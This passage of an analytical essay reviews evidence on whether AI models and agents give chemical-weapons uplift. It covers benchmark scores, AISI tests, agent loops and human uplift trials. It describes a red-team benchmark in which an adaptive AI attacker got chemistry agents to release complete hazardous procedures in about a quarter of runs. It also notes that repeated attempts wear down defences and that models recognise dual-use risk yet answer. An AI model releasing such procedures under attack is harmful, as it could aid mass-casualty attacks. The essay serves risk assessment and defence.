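People who study the internal workings of weapons programmes have made the fullest case for the opposite view. In her 2012 article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a programme can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organise the work and whether the people doing it can learn from one another. Secrecy makes this harder by limiting what they can tell each other. Aum was one of her examples.

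In her book of the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) draws on interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. She found that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much money they had. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), Kathleen Vogel made a related criticism of intelligence agencies, warning that analysts will have blind spots about bioweapons until they examine the social side of the work as closely as the technical side.

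Both scholars wrote before today's AI models, but Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied the argument to AI. In a podcast that George Mason University (2024) summarised, she said that AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This is persuasive for specialised software, which a beginner may not know how to run or interpret, but less so for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and can be asked what went wrong. Even with such an agent, a beginner may not notice that something has gone wrong.

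*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* disputes the idea that AI "de-skills" weapons work. It argues that analysts overrate explicit knowledge (the kind people can write down) and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining the stages of a project. Developers build agents partly to join stages, so that part of the objection may weaken as agents improve. The part about tacit knowledge depends on whether such knowledge is mostly unwritten advice or mostly trained manual and visual skill. Brent and McKelvey lean towards the first view and the scholars towards the second.

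It is unclear how far any of this applies to chemistry. The argument of *Barriers to Bioweapons* depends partly on living organisms reacting to their surroundings and behaving unpredictably, so that handling them takes specialised knowledge. Chemicals don't have to be kept alive. Danzig drew the same contrast from Aum, saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" while in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Bleek agrees that tacit knowledge mattered more in the cult's biological work than in its chemical work.

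So tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier in chemistry than this literature suggests for biology. But Danzig was talking about people with appropriate training, and the dispute over AI agents is about people without it. The scholars' points about management and secrecy carry over to chemistry more easily, because they don't depend on whether the weapon is chemical or biological.

### Old cases and new tools

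Almost all of this happened before AI systems could help much. Binder finds that ideological CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. After Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, several prominent figures had predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). The update date listed for the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* is 31 December 2024, so it can't include what people have done with the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

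The past decline in attacks is somewhat reassuring about how many people want to carry them out. It happened while chemistry information was becoming easier to find online, which is consistent with the view that information was not the main obstacle. The decline could also reflect better policing or the defeat of particular groups. Binder attributes the three main surges in attacks, apart from the Chinese reports of 1998, to Aum, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State.

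New entries in the database may take a long time to show whether AI has made chemical attacks more frequent. Eleven chemical attacks with 100 or more casualties over roughly three decades is between three and four a decade. If AI doubled that rate, the next decade would bring about seven, but even at the old rate, chance alone would produce seven or more in about one decade in 15.

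## Tests of models and chemistry agents working alone

Most past plots predate capable AI agents. Newer evidence comes from tests in which researchers give a model or agent questions or tasks and grade the results. These tests are cheap because they need no volunteers and usually no laboratory. They measure what the AI system can do alone, which affects uplift but isn't the same thing.

### WMDP-Chem

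Many developers use a public multiple-choice test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test's chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, has 408 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

The test is a proxy because a public test containing dangerous answers would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions on knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more checked each chemistry question for sensitive information.

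Li and colleagues tested whether biology scores on these public questions predict knowledge of the dangerous material, using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones. The same link is plausible in chemistry, but it is an assumption.

Recent scores come mostly from developers testing their own models and their competitors'. Reflection published scores in *Beam Model Technical Report*, Amazon in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), and SpaceXAI in *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers the coding model CWM and three rivals. A revised version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) includes an older score for GPT-4.

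| Model | WMDP-Chem score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 87.3% | SpaceXAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 85.3% | SpaceXAI |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.2% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Kimi K3 | 77% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.5% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 71% | *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* |
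| GPT-4 | 69% | *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* |
| CWM | 64.6% | *Code World Model Preparedness Report* |
| Beam | 62.4% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

These scores don't rank the models reliably. With only 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is eight questions. The testing methods also differ. Reflection's testers took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, without letting it write anything. SpaceXAI ran Grok at a high reasoning setting, so part of Grok's lead may come from reasoning before it answered.

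Guessing also inflates the scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). By this formula, Beam's 62.4% corresponds to knowing half the answers, and GLM-5.3's 78.2% to knowing 71%. Even these estimates may be too high, because a model that can rule out two of the four options has an even chance of guessing correctly.

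### Why a right answer is weak evidence

WMDP-Chem is a multiple-choice test, which limits what it can show about real tasks. The model is given each question and only has to recognise the correct answer in a list. Someone with a real task has to work out what to ask, and then fit the answer together with many others in the right order.

Li and colleagues likewise think that a model with a low score on their test probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. A low score is therefore more reassuring than a high score is alarming. None of the models in the table scores close to 25%, so the test doesn't provide that reassurance for any of them.

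A low score is reassuring only if the model was answering as well as it could. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* describes SciGuard, a safety agent built on GPT-4. For this test, the researchers told it to answer at random whenever a question might involve anything harmful. Its score fell from 69% to 43%, although GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry had not changed. If it would also have scored 69% on the questions it flagged, it must have flagged about 59% of the test, which suggests that even a very cautious reader would find about two-fifths of the questions harmless.

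SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 falls below the thresholds in its own safety framework, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because a test without people can't measure uplift. The dispute about public chemistry is also mainly about untrained people. Reflection is more careful and accepts that higher accuracy doesn't by itself demonstrate a capability to make chemical weapons. It also notes that the test doesn't check whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

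GPT-4's 69% may be the most useful score in the table, because the model came out in 2023 and still outscored some models released this year. Models' chemical knowledge, at least as WMDP-Chem measures it, has improved slowly, while agents have improved quickly. People who think information was never the obstacle can point out that models have had much of this knowledge for years, though those who worry about agents can reply that a knowledge test would miss most of what has changed since.

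The developers' test lists also support the complaint in *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* that chemistry gets less attention than biology. SpaceXAI's model card has seven biology tests and one chemistry test, WMDP-Chem, in its section on biological and chemical capabilities, and it lists refusal tests for both subjects elsewhere. Reflection assessed biological risk with knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusal tests and a small trial with people, but its chemical section gives scores only for WMDP-Chem. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models on troubleshooting in biology, but its chemistry tests covered only hazardous knowledge and refusals. It could not rule out that most of the 18 models it tested belonged in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger safeguards. It said that firmer claims would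 need more detailed work.

### ChemSafetyBench

*ChemSafetyBench* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test that covers more kinds of question. It combines about 1,700 chemicals, most of them from official lists of controlled or hazardous substances, with more than 500 question templates to make over 30,000 prompts. Some are yes-or-no questions about a chemical's properties or whether a particular use is acceptable. Others ask how to make a chemical, and GPT-4o grades the quality and safety of those replies.

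Zhao and colleagues found that no model did much better than guessing on the yes-or-no questions. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of true yeses it finds. GPT-4o got 0.63 on properties and 0.69 on uses. If half of the correct answers are yes, a program that always answers yes gets 0.67. Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, matched GPT-4o on properties and came close on uses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a bias in its answers explains this better than knowledge of chemistry does.

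The results are two years old and don't describe current models, but they show how much scores depend on a test's format. GPT-4 scored fairly well on WMDP-Chem, while a later model from the same company scored very poorly on this test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the poor results come from gaps in what the models learned and from the way models split text into fragments, which can break up long chemical names.

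GPT-4o picks out the chemicals named in a reply and checks their hazard labels in an outside database before scoring the reply for safety. But a good warning about a dangerous chemical may name the same chemicals as harmful instructions, so the hazard labels alone can't separate the two.

### AISI's comparisons with experts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models with more than multiple-choice questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models released up to October 2025 with people who have doctorates or equivalent experience.

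AISI's chemistry question set has more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The questions are hard, and human experts scored 48% on them and 38% on a matching set in biology.

In biology, the best models scored about 60% above the experts' baseline, which works out to about 61% of the marks. For chemistry, AISI writes only that performance is "quickly catching up", which could mean catching up with the chemists or with the biology scores. Yet AISI also lists as a milestone that models now outperform PhD-level experts in "chemistry & biology", without separating the two subjects. Citing that milestone as a result about chemistry probably overstates the evidence.

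AISI also asked models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work, for one task each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry. Two AI models graded each protocol out of ten, and a score below five meant that at least one essential component was missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI then had some protocols tried out in a real laboratory, but it describes this as a check on biology protocols, so the chemistry scores seem to depend on the AI graders. AISI says that checking such graders is still a significant part of its work.

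The troubleshooting test comes closer to what a struggling beginner would need. AISI wrote open-ended questions about things that commonly go wrong in experiments. Experts scored 38% on the chemistry questions and 44% on the biology ones. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and AISI says every frontier model it tests now does so. AISI also reports that the most advanced models score almost 90% higher than the 44% expert baseline in biology, but that figure doesn't apply to chemistry.

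These questions still describe the problem in words, so somebody must already have noticed it. AISI's image tests require less from the user. They pair photographs with the kind of vague question a novice would ask, for example about contamination or a reading on a piece of equipment. Models first beat the experts on these tests in mid-2025. This partly supports the LessWrong chemist's suggestion that models that can process images might capture part of tacit knowledge. But a photograph won't show that the user skipped a step an hour earlier, or that a stopper felt loose.

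A model's skill at giving advice is also different from a person's ability to act on it. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model. That result measures how people perform with a model's help, and it needs a comparison group before it can count as uplift.

AISI doesn't seem to have published chemistry scores since then. If the trend in its tests has continued, the best models now score higher than these figures.

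### How a chemistry agent works

The knowledge tests require a model to answer from memory. An agent can look up a chemical's properties in a database, so it doesn't matter much whether the underlying model remembers them. ChemSafetyBench's poor results for models without tools may therefore understate what the same models could do as agents.

Zhao and colleagues describe two chemistry systems from 2023, both built on GPT-4. ChemCrow gave the model 18 expert-designed tools for making organic molecules, finding drugs and designing materials. Coscientist designed and carried out experiments, and in one case it optimised a palladium-catalysed reaction that chemists use to join molecules.

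Agents like these work in a loop. Suppose a teacher wants to match the green of a paint sample using blue food colouring, yellow food colouring and water, and gives an agent control of three small pumps and a colour sensor:

1. **Plan.** The agent decides to begin with equal parts of everything.
2. **Tool use.** It writes a short program that tells each pump how much to release, and runs it.
3. **Result.** The sensor returns a reading, and the mixture is darker and bluer than the sample.
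4. **Revision.** The agent cuts the blue by a third, adds water and tries again.

The agent stops after six or seven rounds, when the reading is close enough to the sample. The teacher didn't need to know anything about mixing colours.

The teacher still had to fill the reservoirs, connect the pumps and decide what counted as close enough. The loop also depends on reliable readings. If the yellow tube gets blocked, every mixture comes out blue, and the agent may keep reducing the blue instead of asking someone to check the tube. A person standing beside the pumps would probably notice the blockage in a few seconds. The agent uses each reading to make its next decision, so an early error can mislead it for the rest of the job.

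ChemCrow and Coscientist are good evidence that the agent loop can work in chemistry, but they show little about what non-experts could do with it, because specialists built both systems and chose the tools. People who see added risk find these systems worrying because once specialists have put their knowledge into a tool, others can use it without having that knowledge. How far this concern applies depends on how much skill the tool still requires.

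### How long a task agents can finish

Agents have improved a great deal since 2023. According to AISI, the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

METR, a research nonprofit, tracks a similar measure called the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at 214 minutes, though a correction in March cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

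These are mostly software tasks. AISI, summarizing METR's work, reports that the trend also appears in mathematics, competitive programming and using a computer by looking at the screen. None of these tasks involves laboratory work, so the results don't show that an agent can now do two working days of chemistry.

One reason is that a programming agent can rerun its code immediately after a mistake, while repeating an experiment takes longer and uses up materials. Fifteen attempts take half an hour at two minutes each, but more than two weeks if each is a day-long experiment. Agents that succeed in software through repeated attempts therefore lose much of that advantage in chemistry, where an agent that needs fewer attempts is far more valuable.

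AISI has one test that resembles preparation for laboratory work, although it is in biology. Agents must design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, entirely on a computer. Given general instructions, agents with search and specialist software could find the pieces they needed but struggled to finish the design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still expects AI help to cut this work from weeks to days.

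In 2025, agents could stall on a long scientific task even when it involved no physical work, though today's agents may not. A chemistry version of this test could use a harmless target and count how many jobs the agent finished without an expert stepping in. The results would be better evidence on the dispute than more WMDP-Chem scores.

### ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench

A capable agent might still refuse to help with dangerous work. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get chemistry and materials agents to release a hazardous procedure.

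The test uses a simulated research workflow in which an agent can search the literature, propose structures, predict properties and assess a plan for making something. Some versions also give the agent a memory that lasts between tasks. There are 432 cases, of which 324 concern chemical hazards and 108 hazardous materials. A second AI system plays the attacker and adapts to what the agent does. A separate judge then grades the final output on a scale from refusal to a complete procedure, and only a complete procedure counts as a success for the attacker.

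Across the four models in the main experiment, agents released a complete procedure in 25.6% of runs. When Yao and colleagues used other attacker models, the average ranged from 18.4% to 26.5%, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good attacker. They also tested several defences, some from general agent security and some designed for chemistry. These lowered the rate to between 9.2% and 22.5%, which means the best defence prevented nearly two-thirds of the failures and the worst about an eighth.

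Yao and colleagues use "complete" to describe what a procedure contains, and they state that they didn't check whether any of the procedures would work. Models often make confident mistakes in chemistry, so the share of runs that released a complete procedure that also worked could be far below 25.6%. They also chose hazards that were already known and didn't compare the agents' output with what a search engine would find, so the test measures how often safeguards fail, not marginal risk.

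It is also uncertain how well the attacker represents a non-expert, since a beginner may be less skilled or less persistent than an AI system built to attack. In some of the cases, the user's request is innocent and the interference comes from elsewhere, which is a danger to honest chemists and has little to do with malicious beginners.

A low rate would not necessarily mean that an agent is safe either. Yao and colleagues point out that a refusal rate doesn't distinguish between an agent that declined and one that failed to finish. Some of today's agents may seem safe only because they can't complete the task, in which case more capable agents would release more complete procedures even with the same safeguards.

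The figures are also rates per run, and a person can try more than once. If the defences had an independent 9.2% chance of failing on each run, they would fail at least once in ten runs 62% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a defence that stops a request once will often stop it again. Still, the calculation shows why developers need to watch accounts for repeated attempts as well as improve the agent's defences.

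Developers can't count on a model giving poor answers when its refusals fail. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that disguised requests tended to produce lower-quality replies, but AISI reports that its more recent attacks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI also finds that safeguards against biological misuse are often stronger than those for other kinds of request, though it doesn't say how those for chemistry compare.

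### What still needs a person, a laboratory or a supplier

Nearly all of these tests took place on a computer. A job can look almost finished when judged by its digital part, even though the physical part has hardly begun.

| Part of the work | What an agent can do on a computer | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Search, compare and summarise published work | Details that nobody wrote down |
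| Planning | Write a protocol and revise it | Evidence that the protocol works |
| Getting materials | Fill in an order | A supplier who agrees to sell |
| Practical work | Write instructions for a person or a machine | Trained hands, or a machine that somebody has set up and maintains |
| Troubleshooting | Interpret readings and photographs | Someone or something to collect them |

The evidence for the middle column is fairly strong and getting stronger, but it has little bearing on the right-hand column, where most objections to the case for added risk belong.

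Automated laboratories are the most direct challenge to the view that tacit knowledge will keep beginners out, because their robots do the measuring, mixing and heating. An agent that can write a protocol can also write the code that the robots follow. In principle, a person with no bench skills could then have an experiment done.

For now, automation shifts the need for practical skill to the people who run the laboratory, who load the chemicals, repair the robots and decide what the machines are allowed to do. The OPCW's group found that such laboratories are still uncommon outside advanced research. Laboratory robots are also mostly built to run many small experiments, so a success on one of them does not solve the problem of scaling up.

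A customer who sends work to someone else's laboratory also gives up privacy. The operator can check who the customer is before accepting work, and staff or software can review a job and refuse it before it runs. Because the machines follow a program, the operator can also keep a record of every step, which nobody has for work on a private bench.

The laboratory's operator is also much better placed than a chatbot's developer to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose and quantity. It knows who is ordering, what substance and how much, and it can ask what the order is for.

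Each of these controls depends on the operator choosing or being required to use it. Identity checks may need to be stronger than an online form. AISI already tests whether AI models can pass simplified versions of the customer checks that financial services require. When an agent places an order, the operator needs to know which person is responsible for it, and a login may not establish that.

If a group buys its own robots, an outside operator can't supervise them. But the group would need people who can install the robots, keep them running and work out why a result looks wrong, which is much of the skill that the robots were supposed to replace.

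## Controlled studies of people planning or answering with AI help

Controlled studies compare people who have AI help with people who don't, whereas tests of a model working alone leave out the user. Researchers can't let volunteers carry out a chemical attack, so they ask them to write plans or answer questions and compare the two groups' scores.

Two recent controlled studies cover chemistry. One found no material uplift from AI help among people with a little chemistry training. In the other, people with chemistry degrees scored about half again as high with AI help.

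### The Amazon and Nemesys experiment

Gupta and colleagues ran the first study, with 527 participants across the four CBRN subjects. They invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. More than 2,000 registered, and the researchers checked whether each one met the entry requirements. For chemistry, participants needed some training but could not be experts.

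The chemical part had 137 participants in three groups:

- 45 people wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with an AI model on the second;
- 47 people wrote a plan with a search engine and did not revise it;
- 45 people wrote a plan with the AI model and did not revise it.

Gupta and colleagues made two comparisons. To test whether AI helps people make a plan, they compared the 45 plans written using AI with the 92 written using a search engine. To test whether it helps people improve a plan, they compared the first group's revised plans with their original ones. AI could help with one and not the other. For example, it might spot problems in an existing plan even if it couldn't help someone write one.

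Participants had six hours on the first day and four on the second. They saw a finished sample beforehand, then completed a form that divided the plan into stages. Each facilitator looked after 5 to 15 people. The AI model was unreleased, and participants knew it only by an invented name. Across the four subjects they held 6,829 conversations with it, or about 19 for each plan written with its help. Participants asked the questions and wrote up the plans themselves, so the experiment was closer to a test of a chatbot than of an agent.

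At least two technical experts and two operational experts then scored each plan without knowing whether AI had helped. Staff had removed phrases that would have revealed this, such as "the LLM told me". Technical experts rated the accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success of each stage. Operational experts rated the non-scientific side, including the chance that the authorities would stop the plot. Both groups also estimated how likely the whole plan was to work. If two experts' scores differed widely, for example by three points on an 11-point scale, another expert scored the plan.

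Two details of the design are unclear. Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had a search engine "instead", so people with the model may not have been able to search the web. If they couldn't, the experiment compared AI with the web, and someone who used both might gain more. The researchers also call the study a randomised controlled trial, but they say only that they balanced the groups by experience with language models, and don't mention assigning people at random.

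### The rule for material uplift

Scores vary from plan to plan, so two groups will differ a little even if AI makes no difference. Some real differences are also too small to matter. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a gain on one of the experts' measures as "material uplift" only if it met two conditions:

- it was statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures they tested;
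- it was at least 10% of the length of the scale, which is 10 percentage points for a likelihood or about one point on an 11-point scale.

The gain had to meet both conditions in both comparisons, making a plan and revising one.

If researchers test 20 measures at the 5% level and AI makes no difference to any of them, they should still expect about one false positive. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 measures, each would be tested at the 0.25% level.

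For example, suppose that plans written with a search engine average a 20% likelihood of success at some stage, and plans written with AI average 32%. That 12-point gain is large enough. But if revising with AI raises the average only from 20% to 27%, the measure still fails, because that 7-point gain is too small.

### No technical uplift in chemistry

Chemistry did not meet the rule. Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift. Operational scores improved when people revised their plans with AI, and this gain came close to the threshold. They consider technical uplift more important for chemical and biological risk, and gave the operational gain low-to-medium priority for further work.

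People who think other obstacles matter most would predict roughly this result. Only the radiological part of the study met the rule, although its groups were slightly smaller than the chemical ones. The design could therefore detect a large enough uplift, so the chemical result is more informative than it would be if no part of the study had found uplift.

Experts still rated the instruction in 69% of the 90 chemical plans made or revised with AI as expert-level or better, meaning it was comparable in accuracy, clarity and depth to the teaching of someone with a relevant PhD. The researchers had set the threshold for concern at 10%.

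The 69% doesn't measure uplift, because Gupta and colleagues report no comparable figure for plans made without AI. Experts rated 68% of the radiological plans as expert-level, almost the same share as in chemistry, yet only one of the two subjects met the rule for material uplift.

Expert-level instruction could have failed to improve plans for at least two reasons. People with a search engine may have found equally good material, which would support the view that the information was already public and usable. Or people with the model may have received excellent advice but not made full use of it, in which case an agent that wrote the plan itself might do better than a chatbot. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

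A further test, which looked for practical scientific instruction, is much weaker evidence. In it, 97.8% of chemistry conversations passed, but a conversation needed only one model reply containing both an instructional keyword, such as "steps", and a scientific one, such as "gram", so an ordinary cooking recipe could pass.

### Rated likelihood of success

Gupta and colleagues also assessed whether assisted plans were reliable by comparing the experts' estimates with the success rates of past chemical plots in POICN, which were 55% for reaching the point of use and 3% for causing at least 100 casualties.

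| Average estimate for chemical plans with AI help | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, plans written with AI | 12% | 17% |
| Delivery, plans revised with AI | 11% | 28% |
| Mass casualties, plans written with AI | 12% | 16% |
| Mass casualties, plans revised with AI | 11% | 23% |

The researchers averaged the figures for the written and revised plans, then used the average from whichever expert group was lower. This was 11% on both questions, far below the 55% threshold and well above the 3% threshold. The operational experts' averages, 23% and 19%, would have led to the same two conclusions.

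The figures cover only plans made with AI help, so neither verdict shows whether AI provided uplift. If plans made with a search engine also averaged 11%, AI help would not be the reason the plans exceeded the 3% threshold.

The two 11% figures are also hard to reconcile with the historical record. A plan can't cause mass casualties unless it reaches the point of use, so if the figures are equal, nearly every plan that reached that point would cause mass casualties. Only about 1 in 19 chemical uses in POICN did. Applying that rate to the 11% for delivery gives a mass-casualty figure of about 0.6%, which is below the threshold, while 11% is above it.

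The mismatch may exist because every plan in the experiment had to aim for at least 100 casualties, while many past plotters probably had smaller aims. If so, 3% is too low a comparison for these plans, because it includes plots that never attempted anything on that scale. The experts may also have found it hard, as most people do, to tell a 1% chance from a 10% one. A few generous estimates can also raise an average considerably. If an expert gives nine plans a 1% chance and a tenth plan 90%, the average is about 10%.

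The 55% threshold includes organised groups and attackers with modest aims, so a beginner's ambitious plan could fall far short of it and still be much better than what the same person would have produced without AI. The most useful finding here may be that the technical experts expected nearly nine in ten of the assisted plans to fail before the point of use, even though experts had rated most of the instruction as excellent.

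### Unexecuted plans, a strict rule and an interested developer

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are only the experts' predictions. AI may make a written plan seem better than it is, but that would exaggerate uplift, so it can't explain why chemistry showed so little.

The more serious problem is that the experiment assessed written plans, so it did not test whether AI helps people correct errors and persist once the work begins. A canoe builder, for example, may gain little from AI when drawing up the plans but a great deal when the hull starts to twist. The case for added risk depends heavily on this later help.

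The organisers also gave everyone some of the help that AI might have supplied. The form put the stages in order, the sample showed what a finished plan looked like, and the facilitators kept people working. This may have led the search-engine group to do better than they would have alone at home, which would make the measured uplift smaller.

The joint rule is stricter than the policy question requires. A person who has AI from the start never needs to revise a plan made without it, so a large gain in making plans would matter even if revision showed no gain. The two comparisons can also conflict. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one subject, which they don't name.

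In chemistry, though, the joint rule probably excluded little of importance. The researchers found no technical uplift, and the operational gain came in revision, where the design is weakest because no group revised its plans without AI. Four more hours and a second look may account for some or all of the improvement.

The 10% minimum matters more, because a rise in the likelihood of success from 2% to 8% would not count, even though it is a fourfold increase. The size of the groups also limits what the study could detect. Suppose estimates of success have a standard deviation (how much they vary between plans) of 20 percentage points, and the correction covers 20 tests. Comparing 45 plans with 92 would then detect a true gain of 20 points almost every time, but a true gain of 10 points only about two times in five. On those assumptions, the chemical result is good evidence against a large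 improvement in planning but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Amazon's involvement is another reason for caution. Its staff helped write the rule and run the test, and the model appears to have been the company's own, since the researchers describe later changes to its training. The choice of threshold can also decide a result. POICN has no biological attack with 100 or more casualties, so Gupta and colleagues used attacks with at least ten casualties to set a threshold of 4%. The biological plans scored 2.6%, which would have exceeded the 2% threshold they chose for radiological plans.

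But the graders didn't know which plans had AI help, and the researchers published results that were awkward for the company, including the radiological uplift and the 69% figure. After the test, Amazon added training data aimed at the radiological problem and updated the model's content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues say the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds, but give no figures for the repeat test. There is no obvious sign that Amazon's interest distorted the chemical result, but an independent team should repeat the experiment, preferably using an agent and including a comparison group that revises its plans without AI.

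### DualChem

The second chemistry study comes from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments. It worked with a US government centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a set of 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including molecular design, purification and managing information. Chemistry experts wrote questions that either an honest researcher or someone with harmful aims might ask, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each one.

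Scale tested more than 30 AI models, which averaged about 50%, with the best scoring about 67%. It also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it.

In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Sehwag says the aim is to find out how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. But people with chemistry degrees are not novices in the usual sense, and Gupta and colleagues would have excluded them for having too much training.

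The result is weak evidence of how much a non-expert would gain. An untrained person has more to learn from a model and so could gain more than 16 points, but could also gain less by asking the wrong questions or misunderstanding the answers.

DualChem provides evidence against the argument that people with training don't need an AI system's help. Its participants had studied chemistry for years and still answered many more questions correctly with AI. However, specialists with long experience beyond a bachelor's degree might gain less.

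The 16-point gain is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Sehwag doesn't say whether people in the comparison group could use a search engine. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what a person already knows, which would fit a comparison group that answered from memory. If that was the design, some of the gain came from being able to look things up, and a search engine might have provided part of it too. Sehwag also doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. So we can't tell from the study how much AI adds to public information, even for people with degrees.

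Scale keeps DualChem's questions private. Max Fenkell, who leads the company's policy work, told FedScoop that this prevents models from having seen the questions before. WMDP-Chem is public, so a model may have learned some of its answers in training. But because DualChem's questions are private, outsiders can't check whether they are good.

#### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

Sehwag reports that models often identified a question as dual-use and then gave a substantial answer. Whether a model recognised the risk was only weakly related to whether it refused.

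Answering isn't necessarily a failure, because a model that refused every dual-use question would be useless to many honest chemists.

More worryingly, the models didn't seem to weigh risk against benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers expected more refusals when risk was high and benefit low, and more answers in the opposite case, but did not find this pattern. The models' ratings of risk severity also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

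These are two separate weaknesses. Training a model to act on its own judgement of risk would help little if that judgement was poor. Even a model with good judgement can't always work out a person's purpose from one question, which is the difficulty that the Chemical Weapons Convention creates for any filter. Account monitoring can use a series of requests, which may reveal a purpose that a single request doesn't. The DualChem results are a reason not to rely on refusals alone, as Sehwag also concludes.

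### Biology trials and the older planning studies

Researchers have run more of these studies in biology, with very different results. Scale Labs found the largest gain in a 2026 study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. This is the same study in which novices who deferred more to a model's output tended to do better. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored trained experts on several of the tests.

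Two trials from 2024, both summarised in a review by Gupta and colleagues, found much less benefit from AI help. RAND, a research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

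| Study | Subject | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Biology | 15 teams | No significant difference in plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Biology | 50 experts and 50 students | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| Scale Labs | Biology | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues, chemical part | Chemistry | 137 people with some training | No material uplift in plans |
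| Sehwag | Chemistry | People with chemistry degrees | From about 32% to about 48% |

The 2024 trials are now mainly of historical interest. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, and with 15 teams it could detect only a very large effect. People who cite these trials as evidence that AI gives no uplift are relying on results from three-year-old models. The trials do show that concluding there was no uplift was reasonable on the evidence at the time, and that such results can go out of date quickly.

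Better models probably explain some of the difference between the results in the table, but the results don't show a steady increase in help as models improve. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues is also from 2026, and biology showed the least uplift of its four subjects, so two studies of the same subject in the same year gave conflicting results.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. Scale Labs used problems whose answers could be marked right or wrong, and some participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours to produce a complete plan, which experts then judged. A model can supply a correct answer directly, but a plan depends on many answers and on how the participant fits them together, so AI help with individual questions will not necessarily lead to a better plan.

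The studies also report gains differently. A ratio of 4.16 could describe a rise from 2% to about 8%, which is too small for the 10-point rule, or a rise from 15% to about 62%, which meets it. Reporting both the ratio and the difference in percentage points would make the studies easier to compare.

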